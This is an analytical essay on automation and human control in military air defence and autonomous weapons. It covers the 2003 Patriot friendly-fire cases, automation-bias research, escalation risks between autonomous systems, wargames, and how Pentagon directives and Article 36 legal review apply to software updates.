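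The real system produced hundreds of false missile tracks, according to Riggs. Nine of the 11 engagements were against real missiles, so at most two of these false tracks led to a launch by a US unit. Some of the others may have vanished before anyone had to decide whether to fire, but crews deliberately rejected some. On the night White died, the crew of another battery about 100 miles to the south saw the symbol for his flight leader's aircraft change to a missile symbol. Riggs's sources say the battery's officers had orders to launch but examined the flight data first, and so did not fire. The next day, the forward battery's radar showed 15 ballistic missiles at once. The crew had lost contact with the command centre and had authority to shoot, but held fire because they no longer trusted the system.

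These episodes suggest that a supervising operator can be useful, given enough time or a reason to doubt the machine. The battery further back had more time, and the crew on the following day had fresh evidence that the machine was wrong.

### Three investigations, three emphases

The main investigations overlap a good deal, but they would lead a reviewer to look in different places first.

| | Hawley, for the Army Research Laboratory | Defense Science Board | Ministry of Defence |
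|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Both shoot-downs | Patriot's performance in the whole war | The Tornado only |
| Main explanation | Crews trusted the automation too much, because of how the Army had designed, tested and taught it | Poor IFF, weak data-sharing and a largely automatic way of operating | Eight factors, including broad criteria, firing doctrine and a faulty IFF |
| Time to decide on the Tornado | Under 10 seconds | No figure in the public summary | About a minute |
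| Main remedies | Operators who make the real decision, and much deeper expertise | Repair IFF, share data better and give operators more control | Better IFF checks and warnings, and closer coordination of airspace |

Some of the differences reflect what each body could change. A British board could recommend a new cockpit warning for the Tornado, but it could not change the US Army's training. The Defense Science Board was also advising on Patriot's successor, so it looked at how the wider network of radars and command posts fitted together.

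The practical disagreement is over how much could be achieved by improving the information without improving the operators. A working IFF would have saved the Tornado. If Hawley is right that the system was tracking a missile that did not exist, IFF might not have saved the F/A-18, because there would have been nothing at the tracked position to answer a query. More data might not have helped either if it came from radars with the same fault. Hawley's remedy of better operators is more convincing for that case, because a skilled operator could have checked whether the supposed missile's speed was plausible for a missile.

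Hawley's review mostly blames design, training and staffing rather than the crews. In this account, the problems began with "undisciplined automation", in which designers automated functions without considering what would be left for people to do. Tests then showed that the software sometimes misclassified tracks, but training concentrated on routine drills and did not cover this. The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in key positions. As a natural result, crews relied too heavily on the automation by the time the war began. McCarthy's (2013) study of the Tornado, *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, starts from the similar premise that accidents can arise from interactions between parts even when no single part has failed.

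*Machine Failing* focuses on how the Pentagon buys and develops software, as an alternative to two older theories, one that regards accidents as inevitable in complex systems and another that studies how certain organisations avoid them. Hawley draws on both older theories, but he also criticises a procurement process in which serious testing comes too late to change the design. The explanations are largely compatible, because someone has to discover that a mode is unsafe among friendly aircraft before anyone can use the available time and money to change it.

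### Weapon Safe and the missing middle

The Air Force, which controlled Patriot's fire, first responded to the second shoot-down by taking away the batteries' authority to engage anything without specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to get permission, so the order in effect removed Patriot from the war. Luckily, Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles.

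The Army later added a function called Weapon Safe, which prevents the system from engaging a track until an operator explicitly consents. Hawley's *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) explains that this has the same effect as putting the launchers on standby, without the drawback. The launchers can presumably stay ready while the system waits for consent, so an order to prepare them no longer also allows the system to fire.

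Weapon Safe directly addresses the launch that the tactical director did not intend. It would have done much less to protect the Tornado, since the crew that shot it down apparently meant to fire, or the F/A-18, if Central Command's version is correct. It also brings back the delay that automatic mode was meant to remove, so a crew facing a heavy missile raid may have to turn it off.

Hawley's broader complaint is that Patriot's automatic mode is mostly "all-or-none". Once it is on, operators have few points at which they can influence how the system chooses and engages targets. An Aegis captain, by comparison, can write a rule that frees the ship's missiles only against low, fast objects in one direction. Patriot did allow some distinctions between threats in 2003, since the batteries near Karbala were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles specifically. That did not protect the F/A-18,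 because the system had classified it as a ballistic missile, and separate settings for each threat depend on correct classification.

A more useful intermediate step would let the computer prepare the shot but hold fire when the evidence conflicts, for example when a supposed missile is flying at the speed of a jet. Riggs's account suggests that Patriot could already display this information in 2003, but only if an operator asked for it.

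The Army also taught crews to question the system's labels and gave them practice with incidents like those of 2003. But according to Hawley's 2007 review, simulated fratricides and the conditions that lead to them were still "all-too-frequent" in a 2006 test of new software written partly to correct faults seen in the war. Ten years later, he reported that similar incidents still occurred in tests, especially when events departed from the script. He concluded that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic, whatever its official mode.

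### Watching a machine that is nearly always right

Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre, asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Psychologists had been studying that problem since the Second World War. Norman Mackworth (1948) had people watch a pointer move round a dial for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed noticeably more jumps after the first half-hour. A Patriot shift lasts much longer, and the crew may never see the event they are watching for.

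Automation bias, meaning unwarranted reliance on what an automated system reports or recommends, can mislead even an alert operator. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave students a simple simulated flying task with accurate gauges. Some also had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid did not flag an event, those students responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students without it. When the aid gave a wrong instruction to act, they followed it in about 65 per cent of cases, although the gauges contradicted it.

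The second kind of error resembles the Tornado shootdown, in which the system recommended an attack that a closer look might have ruled out. But a Patriot crew that wrongly rejects a warning may die, a danger that students in a laboratory do not face. Fear could make soldiers check more carefully or fire sooner, so the laboratory percentages should not be applied to Patriot crews.

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn used a much larger sample in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), a survey experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile, and could revise their answers after receiving advice from a human analyst or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly reluctant to follow its advice. Over-reliance appeared among those with a little knowledge of AI and levelled off among those with the most.

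If soldiers behave similarly, a short course could be worse than it looks, because it might give operators enough familiarity to trust a system but not enough to recognise its mistakes. That fits Hawley's description of crews who had mastered the drills without learning when the software was likely to fail. Applying the result to soldiers is still an extrapolation, because the participants were members of the public looking at pictures, with no commander, radio or incoming missile. The experiment is good evidence that over-reliance varies with knowledge, but it only weakly indicates how often a trained crew would rely too much on a system.

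These studies and the 2003 cases give reason to worry that the more reliable a system is, the less practice its operator gets in overruling it, and the more sensible it seems to accept its output. A reviewer should therefore ask how often crews reject false alarms in realistic exercises, including alarms that come after hours of quiet, and not only whether regulations require an operator to be present.

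### Beyond Patriot

In *Meaning-less Human Control*, Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts extend the argument to air defence in general. They examine Patriot alongside the destruction of three airliners: Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over Ukraine in 2014, and Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 near Tehran in 2020. They argue that decades of added automation have reduced operators to a minimal and sometimes meaningless role in individual decisions. In their view, meaningful control requires operators who understand how the system selects targets, know enough about the surrounding situation, and can question the machine's assessment in the time available.

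All three conditions were missing to some degree in the Patriot cases. They also set a higher standard than the usual test of whether a person pressed the button. But Bode and Watts chose their four cases because something had gone wrong, so the cases cannot show how often supervision fails. Not all of them point to automation as the cause, either. Iran's investigation of Flight 752 blamed a crew that had moved its launcher without realigning the radar, which made the airliner seem to come from the wrong direction. The operator then fired without approval from his superiors. Those were failures of information and discipline. A more automatic launcher with the same misaligned radar could have fired on the airliner too.

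The strongest counter-example is the case of the cruiser USS Vincennes, which shot down Flight 655 and killed all 290 people aboard. Rear Admiral William Fogarty's inquiry (1988) found that the ship's Aegis system had correctly recorded the airliner climbing steadily, while men in the combat information centre reported that it was descending towards them. The crew had about seven minutes between the airliner's take-off and the shot, far longer than either Patriot crew. The captain himself decided to fire, after the ship's radio warnings went unanswered.

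Fogarty's inquiry attributed much of this to stress and to "scenario fulfilment", in which people fit new information to their expectations. Once somebody had identified the aircraft as an Iranian F-14, reports that it was descending made more sense to the crew than the correct altitude figures. The case shows that requiring human consent does not guarantee careful judgement, and that a crew can trust the machine too little as well as too much.

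This does not mean that the Vincennes should have been in automatic mode. Hawley's 2007 review lists the disaster among the warnings that Patriot's evaluators should have heeded, because he sees the same weakness in both cases. People had to supervise a complicated system without clearly understanding the information it gave them. A console that clearly indicated that the aircraft was climbing might have helped the Vincennes crew, and one that clearly indicated that the target was too slow for a ballistic missile might have helped the Patriot crews. Both designs would use the computer to flag evidence against an assessment, whether it came from a person or from the software.

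### What recent friendly-fire cases can add

On 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an F/A-18 over the Red Sea. Fabey's *Investigation continues into friendly fire shoot-down of F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that both aviators ejected safely. The jet had been mistaken for a Houthi missile, according to New Lines Magazine's *A friendly fire incident in Kuwait points to the peril of AI*. The incident's resemblance to the Patriot cases of 2003 and the ship's Aegis system do not establish that the automation fired.

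The published findings do not justify that assumption. *Five minutes of chaos* (Seck, 2025) reports that a command investigation blamed a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* adds that Houthi drones and anti-ship missiles had arrived earlier than the crew expected, and that there was a near miss with another aircraft. TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released* describes other trouble during the carrier group's deployment, including a collision with a cargo ship. Poor training and faulty equipment can lead to a wrongful shot in any of the four Aegis modes, so these findings do not show which one the cruiser was using. They support Hawley's view that a crew's preparation matters as much as its console.

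The losses over Kuwait in March 2026 are a still weaker basis for conclusions about automatic fire. Three American F-15Es went down during the US campaign against Iran, and all six crew members survived. JNS's *Kuwait shot US pilots down in 'apparent friendly fire,' American military says* quotes Central Command's statement that Kuwaiti air defences had "mistakenly shot down" the jets during an attack by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones. Ryan's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* summarises press reports that a single Kuwaiti fighter may have fired three missiles, though many readers would take "air defences" to mean missile batteries such as Patriot. Officials had not confirmed the reports when Ryan wrote.

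By September 2026, the Congressional Research Service was listing all three aircraft as friendly-fire losses, according to *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (Valduga, 2026). The listing attributes the losses to friendly forces but does not establish how the shots came about. If a pilot fired them, the incident was a case of human misidentification, like the Vincennes, and has little bearing on automatic modes. If a ground battery fired after all, a comparison with the Patriot shoot-downs of 2003 would require investigators to publish the battery's engagement mode, the label on its screen and the time its crew had to decide.

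## How two sides' settings can escalate a conflict

In 2003, an American F-16 pilot fired on a Patriot battery after its radar mistakenly locked on to his aircraft. He destroyed the radar, but nobody died, so Scharre calls the incident a near miss. The escalation stopped there because the pilot and the battery's crew belonged to the same coalition and could soon find out what had happened. Two rivals in a crisis would have much less reason to believe that the first move was a mistake.

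### Four ways for machines to make a crisis worse

**A false alarm can draw return fire.** Suppose uncrewed patrol boats from two rival navies are 3 kilometres apart, and one boat's software misclassifies the other's routine turn as an attack. It fires, and the other boat fires back. The second boat is responding correctly to a real attack, and its navy will have good evidence that the rival started the fight. People can sometimes stop this kind of escalation. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, thought a real first strike would involve far more, and he reported a malfunction. Sunlight reflected off clouds had triggered the false alarm.

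**Each side may raise its autonomy setting because it expects the other to.** If one boat needs 8 seconds to get consent to fire and its rival fires after 1 second, the slower boat will probably lose any exchange. A commander who suspects that the rival has switched to automatic mode has a reason to switch too, even if an attack seems unlikely, and the rival can reason the same way. If both switch, neither is faster, and neither requires consent before firing. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2021) warns that competitive pressure could lead militaries to hand over control in this way, leaving people less able to manage escalation or end a war.

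**Two systems may interact in ways that neither side tested.** One navy might program its boats to turn towards any unidentified vessel within 600 metres, to get a better camera view. Its rival might program its boats to fire on any vessel that turns towards them at that distance. Each rule could pass its own navy's tests, yet the boats would fight whenever they met. If two guns have 72 operating states each, there are 5,184 possible pairings, and rivals will not share their software for testing. Leys (2018), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises*, argues that experience will not solve this, because lessons from two old systems may not apply to their replacements. He adds that a perfectly predictable weapon would be vulnerable to a more adaptable enemy.

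**Someone may trigger the weapon on purpose.** The Israeli Harpy drone searches for enemy radars and dives into them. Leys, in *Autonomous Weapon Systems, International Crises, and Anticipatory Self-Defense* (2020), imagines Hamas putting a targeting radar on a school roof to provoke a Harpy into firing the first shot. A third party that wanted two navies to fight could do something similar with a decoy. Deliberate deception is harder to guard against than an ordinary false alarm because the deceiver can choose the worst moment and keep trying.

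### Why restraint is hard to signal

A navy can show restraint by keeping a ship in port or pointing its guns away from a rival, but it can't easily do so through an engagement mode, because an uncrewed boat waiting for consent looks exactly like one that is ready to fire by itself. Its government can announce that the boat is in semi-automatic mode, but a government planning an attack would announce the same thing. Inspectors could examine the software, but they would also learn the target criteria, and an operator could change the mode as soon as they left. Leys adds that militaries may want to keep a machine's authority secret for strategic reasons.

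A rival can learn a little about a boat's autonomy setting from how the boat behaves. If it returns fire within half a second, no person approved the shot. If it takes 20 seconds, a person may have approved it, or the software may have waited. The rival can therefore sometimes confirm that a setting is high but can hardly ever confirm that it is low. A cautious commander will then assume it is high, which makes it more likely that both sides will raise their settings.

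### A simple model of replies

A small model shows why these settings matter so much. It is only an illustration, and its figures are invented. Suppose each automatic shot provokes, on average, r automatic shots in reply. A false alarm causes one shot, which provokes r shots, which provoke r² more, and so on. The expected total is

1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1 / (1 − r), as long as r is below 1.

If r is 0.5, one false alarm leads to an average total of 2 shots, including the mistaken one. If r is 0.9, the average is 10. If r is 1 or more, the expected total is infinite. Some exchanges would still end by chance, but others could continue until the ammunition ran out or somebody intervened. A small change in r has the most effect when r is close to 1. Cutting r from 0.9 to 0.8 lowers the average total by 5 shots, while cutting it from 0.3 to 0.2 lowers it by less than a fifth of a shot.

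Designers and commanders can influence r. Suppose a boat's software treats 45 per cent of the rival's shots as attacks that call for a reply, and fires twice each time, giving an r of 0.9. If both sides adopt the same restriction, the results are as follows.

| Restriction on both sides | r | Expected shots in all |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9 | 10 |
| One shot per reply instead of two | 0.45 | 1.8 |
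| A delay in which sensors rule out a third of the replies | 0.6 | 2.5 |
| Required consent, with operators refusing 40 per cent of replies | 0.54 | 2.2 |
| All three | 0.18 | 1.2 |

The rows with consent include the replies that operators approve, although these are no longer automatic. If operators approved every reply, consent would not reduce r.

A delay can help even when it leaves r unchanged. If r is 2 and a new round of replies comes every 5 seconds, the two sides will have fired about 127 shots after half a minute. If each side waits another 10 seconds before replying, they will have fired about 7, and people have a much better chance of stopping the exchange. But a ship's crew cannot wait 10 seconds when a supersonic missile is 5 kilometres away, so the delay makes sense before firing at a boat or a launcher but not at a missile in flight. Shooting down a missile also gives the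 other side less reason to reply, because it doesn't threaten the people or equipment that launched it.

If the two sides have different values of r, the product of the two determines whether the exchange can run away. Suppose one navy's boats fire an average of 1.5 shots for every shot at them, while the other's fire 0.2. The product is 0.3, which is below 1, so the exchange will end. If the restrained navy fires first by mistake, it fires about 1.4 shots in all and receives about 2.1. One side can therefore prevent a runaway exchange without an agreement, even if its rival doesn't believe that it has lowered its settings, but it takes more fire than it returns.

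The model treats all shots alike, although sinking a crewed ship matters far more than hitting a drone. It also keeps r constant, although frightened crews might raise their settings after the first exchange. An average of 0.5 could hide the fact that a system usually holds fire but occasionally launches ten missiles. The model doesn't include a government's decision to retaliate hours later, which could matter more than the original exchange. It also leaves out the harm from failing to answer a real attack. A navy could reduce its r to zero by never firing back, but it would then lose to any determined enemy.

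### The damage possible before a human regains control

The model assumes that a mistake begins with a single shot, but a faulty weapon may fire many before anyone stops it. Scharre calls the harm it can do in that time its "damage potential". This depends on the operator's reaction time, the weapon's warhead and targets, how fast it attacks, how much ammunition it carries and how far it can travel.

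Weapons that attack radars could all use the same seeker but pose different risks if it failed. The American HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes, and its operator has to launch it at a known or likely radar. The Harpy can search a wide area for more than two and a half hours, so a faulty one has more opportunities to find the wrong target, but it can destroy only one. A reusable drone with several missiles might patrol for 8 to 24 hours and keep attacking the wrong targets until it ran out of missiles. If a human had to approve each attack, the drone could still make a mistake, but the operator could refuse the next attack.

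In Scharre's comparison, the probability of error can be the same in every case, but a military might reasonably accept a small risk from one HARM and reject the same risk from a fleet of drones. If 50 drones with four missiles each shared one software fault, they could in principle make 200 mistaken attacks. Human crews make mistakes too, but thousands of people are very unlikely to make the same mistake at once. Arms Control Association's *Stopping 'Killer Robots'* points out that the danger of rapid friendly fire gives militaries their own reason to keep people in the decision chain.

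Launching a Harpy is already a decision to use force, because nobody can recover it afterwards. In a crisis, however, a commander can send a reusable armed drone on patrol while hoping that it will never fire. If the drone is in automatic mode, Scharre argues, the commander may have delegated the decision to start a war. The commander could have sensible reasons for choosing that mode, such as keeping a crew out of danger and letting the drone defend itself when the enemy jams its link.

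### What the flash crash can teach

Many writers fear a "flash war", a term that CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* also uses. The term comes from the stock-market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones index fell nearly 10 per cent within minutes. According to the official report, an automated program made sales in 20 minutes that would normally have taken several hours, and high-frequency trading programs then drove prices down further. Other researchers dispute that explanation. In 2015, American prosecutors charged a London trader with manipulating the market, so deliberate deception may have contributed to the crash, along with an untested interaction between programs.

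The crash is good evidence that competing programs can produce a result none of their owners wanted, faster than people can react. Leys gives a simpler example, in which two sellers' pricing programs on Amazon raised the price of a textbook about flies to $23.7 million. But a trading program can make thousands of trades a second, while a missile flying at 300 metres per second needs 10 seconds to cover 3 kilometres, and a launcher soon runs out of missiles. Comparing weapons to trading programs therefore exaggerates how fast a fight between ships could escalate. The comparison fits cyber and electronic warfare better, because both attack and defence can run at the speed of software.

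In another respect, the comparison with stock trading understates the danger. Stock exchanges have "circuit breakers" that halt trading when prices fall too quickly, and these were triggered more than 1,000 times on one day in August 2015. As Scharre observes, nobody can call a time-out in a war. Each military has to build its own circuit breakers, and it can't be sure that its rival has done the same.

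### When a machine fires first in self-defence

Leys asks when a state could lawfully let an autonomous weapon fire before an attack has landed. He uses a standard from an 1842 letter by the American secretary of state Daniel Webster about the *Caroline*, a steamer that British forces had destroyed. Under this standard, the need for self-defence must be "instant, overwhelming, and leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Some lawyers reject any right to strike first, but Leys assumes that a state may do so when it meets this standard.

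On his reading of international law, a state whose weapon fires at an imaginary attack has broken the law even if its sensors gave it good reason to fire, because the International Court of Justice asks whether force was actually necessary. The state also has to prove that the threat was real. That could be impossible with a Harpy, which destroys its data when it hits the target unless it has already sent them elsewhere.

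In its 1986 *Nicaragua* judgment, the International Court of Justice distinguished sending armed groups across a border, which can be an armed attack, from supplying weapons, which is not. If a court treated autonomous weapons like supplied weapons, an attack that no commander had ordered might not count as an armed attack, in which case the victim state would have no right to respond with force. Leys recognises that many people will find this hard to accept, and suggests that courts could instead treat a small attack like a minor border clash, for which the state is responsible but which does not justify a war. A government whose sailors had just died would probably not hold back because of a legal distinction, but if it already wanted to avoid a war, the rule could help it explain its restraint to the public.

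### RAND's wargame

The American research organisation RAND used a wargame to try to study these problems, and reported it in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). The players worked through a future conflict in East Asia in which China, the United States, Japan and South Korea had all deployed many autonomous systems. Japan's Sasakawa Peace Foundation has described the main moves.

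China declared that it would impose its will on the region, and the United States launched a cyberattack that cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from a central AI system. Japan and the United States then held exercises near the Senkaku Islands, with their ships' missile defences set to fully autonomous. China only watched the exercises, but its AI then sent a single destroyer to blockade a Japanese port, which confused the American side and achieved nothing.

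China moved on to unrestricted submarine operations and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship. When Japan and the United States sent craft to hunt submarines, China shot down autonomous aircraft among them. The allies then sank a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths. China replied with a large missile attack on the allied fleets, which took casualties and withdrew. The game ended there, but the American side said it would have considered attacking China's aircraft carriers next.

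RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation in its wargame, and that players used different autonomy settings to signal resolve. It also suggested that escalation is less likely when people make the decisions and most of the forces in the field are machines. The opposite arrangement is the most dangerous, because machines make the decisions while people are in the line of fire. Japan and the United States were closer to the safer arrangement, but they often ended up reacting to China.

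The Sasakawa account only partly supports the conclusion about speed. It attributes the escalation mainly to misunderstanding and to the feeling that attacking uncrewed craft was not very serious. People decided to sink the crewed submarine after a series of moves, so a fast exchange between machines does not explain the sinking. The fully autonomous missile defences, the clearest example of a raised setting, did not provoke an attack at the time. If they were meant as a signal, it is hard to know how the Chinese side understood them.

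One game can show that a sequence of events is imaginable, but not how likely it is. Different players might have ignored the lone destroyer or stopped after losing the drones. Judging by the two accounts, RAND did not play the same scenario without autonomous systems, so we can't say that the conflict would have gone better with ordinary ships. RAND calls the study exploratory and recommends more games. A more informative experiment would have many groups play the same crisis with only the engagement mode changed.

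### The case for automation in a crisis

People can come close to starting a war even when no software is involved. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped practice depth charges near the Soviet submarine B-59. Its officers had been out of contact with their superiors for two days, the temperature on board had reached 45 degrees, and they had permission to use nuclear torpedoes. The second-in-command, Vasili Arkhipov, refused to agree to a launch. Leys tells the story as a warning about replacing people like Arkhipov, but fear and exhaustion, which machines don't feel, had also made a launch more likely.

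The loss of an uncrewed craft may also provoke less anger. Erik Lin-Greenberg used wargames, surveys and discussions to compare reactions to the loss of drones and crewed aircraft. According to The Forge, an Australian military website, he found that participants retaliated less aggressively when a drone was lost. The Forge argues that this may encourage leaders to take more risks, because they expect mild consequences. If both are true, retaliation could become more common overall. For example, if removing the crew halved the chance that an incident led to retaliation but tripled the number of incidents, retaliation would become 50 per cent more common.

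The Forge's examples are inconclusive. After Iran shot down an American RQ-4 drone in 2019, President Trump ordered a strike, then cancelled it less than an hour before it was due, partly because he thought it disproportionate. The United States used cyberattacks instead. The Forge counts this as escalation, and it was, but the absence of a crew probably also made the strike easier to call off. In February 2018, Israel shot down an Iranian drone that had entered its airspace from Syria and bombed the base that had launched it. Syrian missiles then brought down an Israeli F-16, and Israel struck targets near Damascus. That exchange began with a drone but grew after Israel lost a crewed aircraft.

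A machine's mistake might also give leaders a reason not to retaliate. In 2019, Trump suggested that a "loose and stupid" Iranian officer had shot down the drone by mistake. Leys thinks governments could similarly blame a technical fault, perhaps while paying compensation. But the other government must be willing to accept the explanation, and Iran's leaders did not accept that the destruction of Flight 655 was an accident.

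The best argument for automation is that a captain whose ship can reliably shoot down missiles has less reason to fire first at an aircraft that might launch them. If the ship's defences stop nine missiles out of ten, the expected harm from waiting falls from 100 units to 10. With the weights used earlier, the threshold for firing at a possible airliner then rises from 74 to about 97 per cent. This argument supports automatic missile interception but does not extend to weapons that fire at ships, aircraft or launchers.

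Rivals may still find strong defences threatening, because a country that can stop most retaliation has less to fear from attacking first. The Arms Control Association also expects small, stealthy or low-flying autonomous weapons to make disarming surprise attacks easier. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (Altmann and Sauer, 2017) found that the effect of these weapons on peace and stability had received comparatively little systematic attention. Whether automation helps or harms stability overall probably depends on whether it improves interception more than attack, and that may differ between the open sea and a crowded border.

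### Has it happened?

As of 2020, Leys knew of no case in which two sides' autonomous weapons had escalated a confrontation by reacting to each other. The incidents that The Forge discusses are not examples either, since they mostly involve remotely piloted drones and people decided on the retaliation. On the Vincennes, Aegis had the correct data and the crew misread them, although The Forge and Leys both cite the incident as an error by an automated system. The F-16 that fired on the Patriot radar comes closer, since equipment on one side prompted a shot from the other, but a pilot took that shot.

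Concern about this danger therefore rests on argument, accidents within one military and comparisons with other fields. A case could also occur without outsiders recognising it, because investigators would need records from both sides to establish that two machines had triggered each other, and rivals would have little reason to share them.

### Agreements about incidents and limits

Existing rules for encounters at sea and in the air were written for craft with people aboard. Breaking Defense reports on a wargame by Tom Shugart, a retired American submarine commander at CNAS, who examined how those rules apply to uncrewed craft. Some require precautions that an uncrewed vessel cannot take, such as keeping a constant lookout. Others, including memoranda between the United States and China, explicitly cover only crewed craft.

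The 1972 US-Soviet agreement on incidents at sea is a useful model. It forbade ships to simulate attacks by aiming their weapons at the other side's ships, and both navies could see whether a crew was obeying that rule. A version for uncrewed boats could set minimum distances from crewed ships and ban the boats from pointing targeting radars at them. A boat travelling at 20 metres per second covers 500 metres in 25 seconds, but needs 100 seconds to cover 2 kilometres. A larger minimum distance would therefore give a ship's captain time to call the boat's operator before deciding whether to fire.

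Rules could also require uncrewed boats to identify themselves with a light or radio signal. A captain would then know that sinking one would kill nobody, which might prevent a wider fight afterwards but might also make the captain more willing to sink it.

An agreed limit on engagement modes or automatic shots would be much harder to check, for the same reasons that restraint is hard to signal. Governments could instead agree to keep armed uncrewed craft out of a disputed area, since each side could see a violation. A navy should still limit its own automatic return fire, because the reply model suggests that one side's restraint can stop a runaway exchange.

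A hotline would let a government explain a mistake quickly, but the other side would have to believe the explanation. The Soviet Union could have called Washington during the 1983 alarm, but Scharre points out that the Americans would have denied an attack whether or not they had launched one. An explanation would be more convincing if it came with a visible action, such as recalling every boat of the same type.

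Leys proposes several limits that a military could build into its own weapons. One is that a weapon should transmit the data behind its decision to a friendly system before it fires, so that investigators can examine the data later. He calls this an "orange box", after the flight recorders on airliners. The record would help an honest government reconstruct an accident, but a rival might suspect that somebody had edited it, and the weapon could not send the data through heavy jamming.

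Leys also wants weapons' settings to depend on whether a war is still going on. In January 1815, British and American troops fought the Battle of New Orleans after their governments had signed a peace treaty, because the news had not arrived. An autonomous submarine that had lost contact could likewise keep attacking and wreck a ceasefire. Leys suggests a simple radio message that would switch it between wartime and peacetime rules. If it received no confirmation for, say, 72 hours, it would return to peacetime rules and fire only against an immediate threat. An enemy could exploit this by jamming or forging the message, so the submarine might not fire on a legitimate target. Leys accepts that risk because holding fire does not break the law or start a war.

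His most demanding proposal is that a swarm of uncrewed weapons should take the first hit in a crisis unless people are in danger. If a missile seemed likely to destroy 5 to 10 per cent of the swarm, the drones could take evasive action but could not fire back until it had exploded. A false alarm would not cause them to fire, because nothing would explode, and anyone trying to trick them into firing would have to use a real weapon. The rule suits large numbers of cheap drones better than a single expensive boat, which might not survive to fire back.

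## What approval rules and law require of an adjustable weapon

Limits like the ones Leys proposes help only if somebody checks for them before a weapon enters service, and again whenever its software changes. Governments usually check at a few fixed points, such as when a programme begins or the first weapons reach the troops. An adjustable weapon fits this system badly because reviewers have to approve a range of settings, and the crew picks one later.

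### Which setting counts?

A reviewer could classify the weapon by the setting in use, its default or its maximum. The setting in use most affects the risk to a passing airliner, but operators can change it in seconds and a reviewer can't know it in advance. The weapon is at its default most of the time, but not during the kind of raid for which the navy bought it. Classifying by the maximum is the most cautious option, but it would cover too many weapons. Many drones that track targets would need only new software to select them as well, so reviewers would spend much of their time on weapons that nobody plans to use that way.

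The Department of Defense classifies these weapons by intention. Its directive exempts semi-autonomous weapons from senior review if they have no "modes of operation in which they are intended to function" autonomously. The directive's flow chart uses a slightly different test, whether the weapon is "only intended to be used" semi-autonomously. If a turret has a working automatic mode that its owners promise not to use, the mode itself suggests an intention under the main text, since engineers rarely build a mode they expect no one to use, but the promise may be enough to avoid review under the flow chart. Officials could reasonably disagree, and a Pentagon working group exists partly to advise on whether a particular weapon needs senior approval.

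A better test would classify a weapon by the highest setting that a crew or commander can reach without new software or further approval. South Korea's Super aEgis II turret would count as automatic if everyone on the shift knew the password. A drone that needed an update before it could choose targets would count as semi-autonomous until it received the update. The test's reliability would therefore depend on how well updates are reviewed.

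### An update that makes a turret automatic

Suppose an army buys a turret to shoot down drones over a base. It arrives with only a semi-automatic mode, so it needs no senior review. Two years later, the manufacturer offers a software update that lets the turret fire without consent, with no change to the hardware. Under the directive, whether the turret now needs senior review depends on what the army intends to do with the new software.

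| Intended use after the update | Senior review? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic fire at drones in sudden or massed attacks on a staffed base, with an operator who can stop it | No | It fits the local-defence exemption |
| The same, at a depot where nobody works | Yes | The exemption covers only installations with personnel |
| The same, on a deployed uncrewed boat to protect the boat | No | A separate exemption covers uncrewed craft |
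| Automatic fire at intruders on foot | Yes | Neither exemption allows people as targets |
| Consent still required, but for slower targets too | No | The turret is still semi-autonomous |

Only the depot's turret needs senior review, which is odd because the depot and the boat are both unoccupied and a wrongful shot from either could kill the same pilot.

When the directive requires that review, it must take place both before formal development and before fielding. For an update, it is hard to tell when the first review is due, because formal development begins at a set milestone in the largest programmes and after a preliminary design review in others, and a software patch may have neither. Fielding is easier to recognise because the directive defines it as making a weapon available for operational use, regardless of how the Pentagon bought it. Installing the update on turrets in service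 should therefore trigger the second review even if everyone overlooked the first. Tests, exercises and experiments do not count as fielding, so a unit could try out automatic mode on a range before the second review.

Even when an update is exempt, officials are supposed to document why the turret qualifies, lawyers have to review the modification, and testers have to examine it. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, guidance in force since 8 September 2026 also requires a human to review and approve AI-generated changes to safety-critical functions. That review should catch a coding mistake, but confirming that automatic mode works as specified does not settle whether the army should have it.

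An update to a weapon that has already passed senior review needs a new review if the algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures "substantially differ" from those that officials approved. Comparing each update with the approved version matters because small changes can add up. Suppose ten updates lower the turret's minimum target speed from 200 to 50 metres per second, in steps of 15. A reviewer who compared each version with the one before might call every change minor, but together they let the turret fire at light aircraft, which the approved version could not do. The directive gives no number for "substantially", so a programme office that wants to avoid a review can argue that its changes are too small to require one.

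The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review and its checklist in cases of urgent military need, but the directive's separate requirements for testing and legal review still apply.

### Article 36 and the lawyers' review

Many other countries are bound by Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions. It requires a government that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The United States has not ratified the protocol, but the directive requires legal reviews anyway and explicitly covers modifications.

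If a software update lets an old turret fire without human consent, a government would have a weak argument that the update is not a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" under Article 36. The first legal review may have concluded that the turret can distinguish an attacking drone from a civilian aircraft partly because an operator would look at each target. After the update, the software has to make that distinction by itself, so that reason for the earlier conclusion no longer applies.

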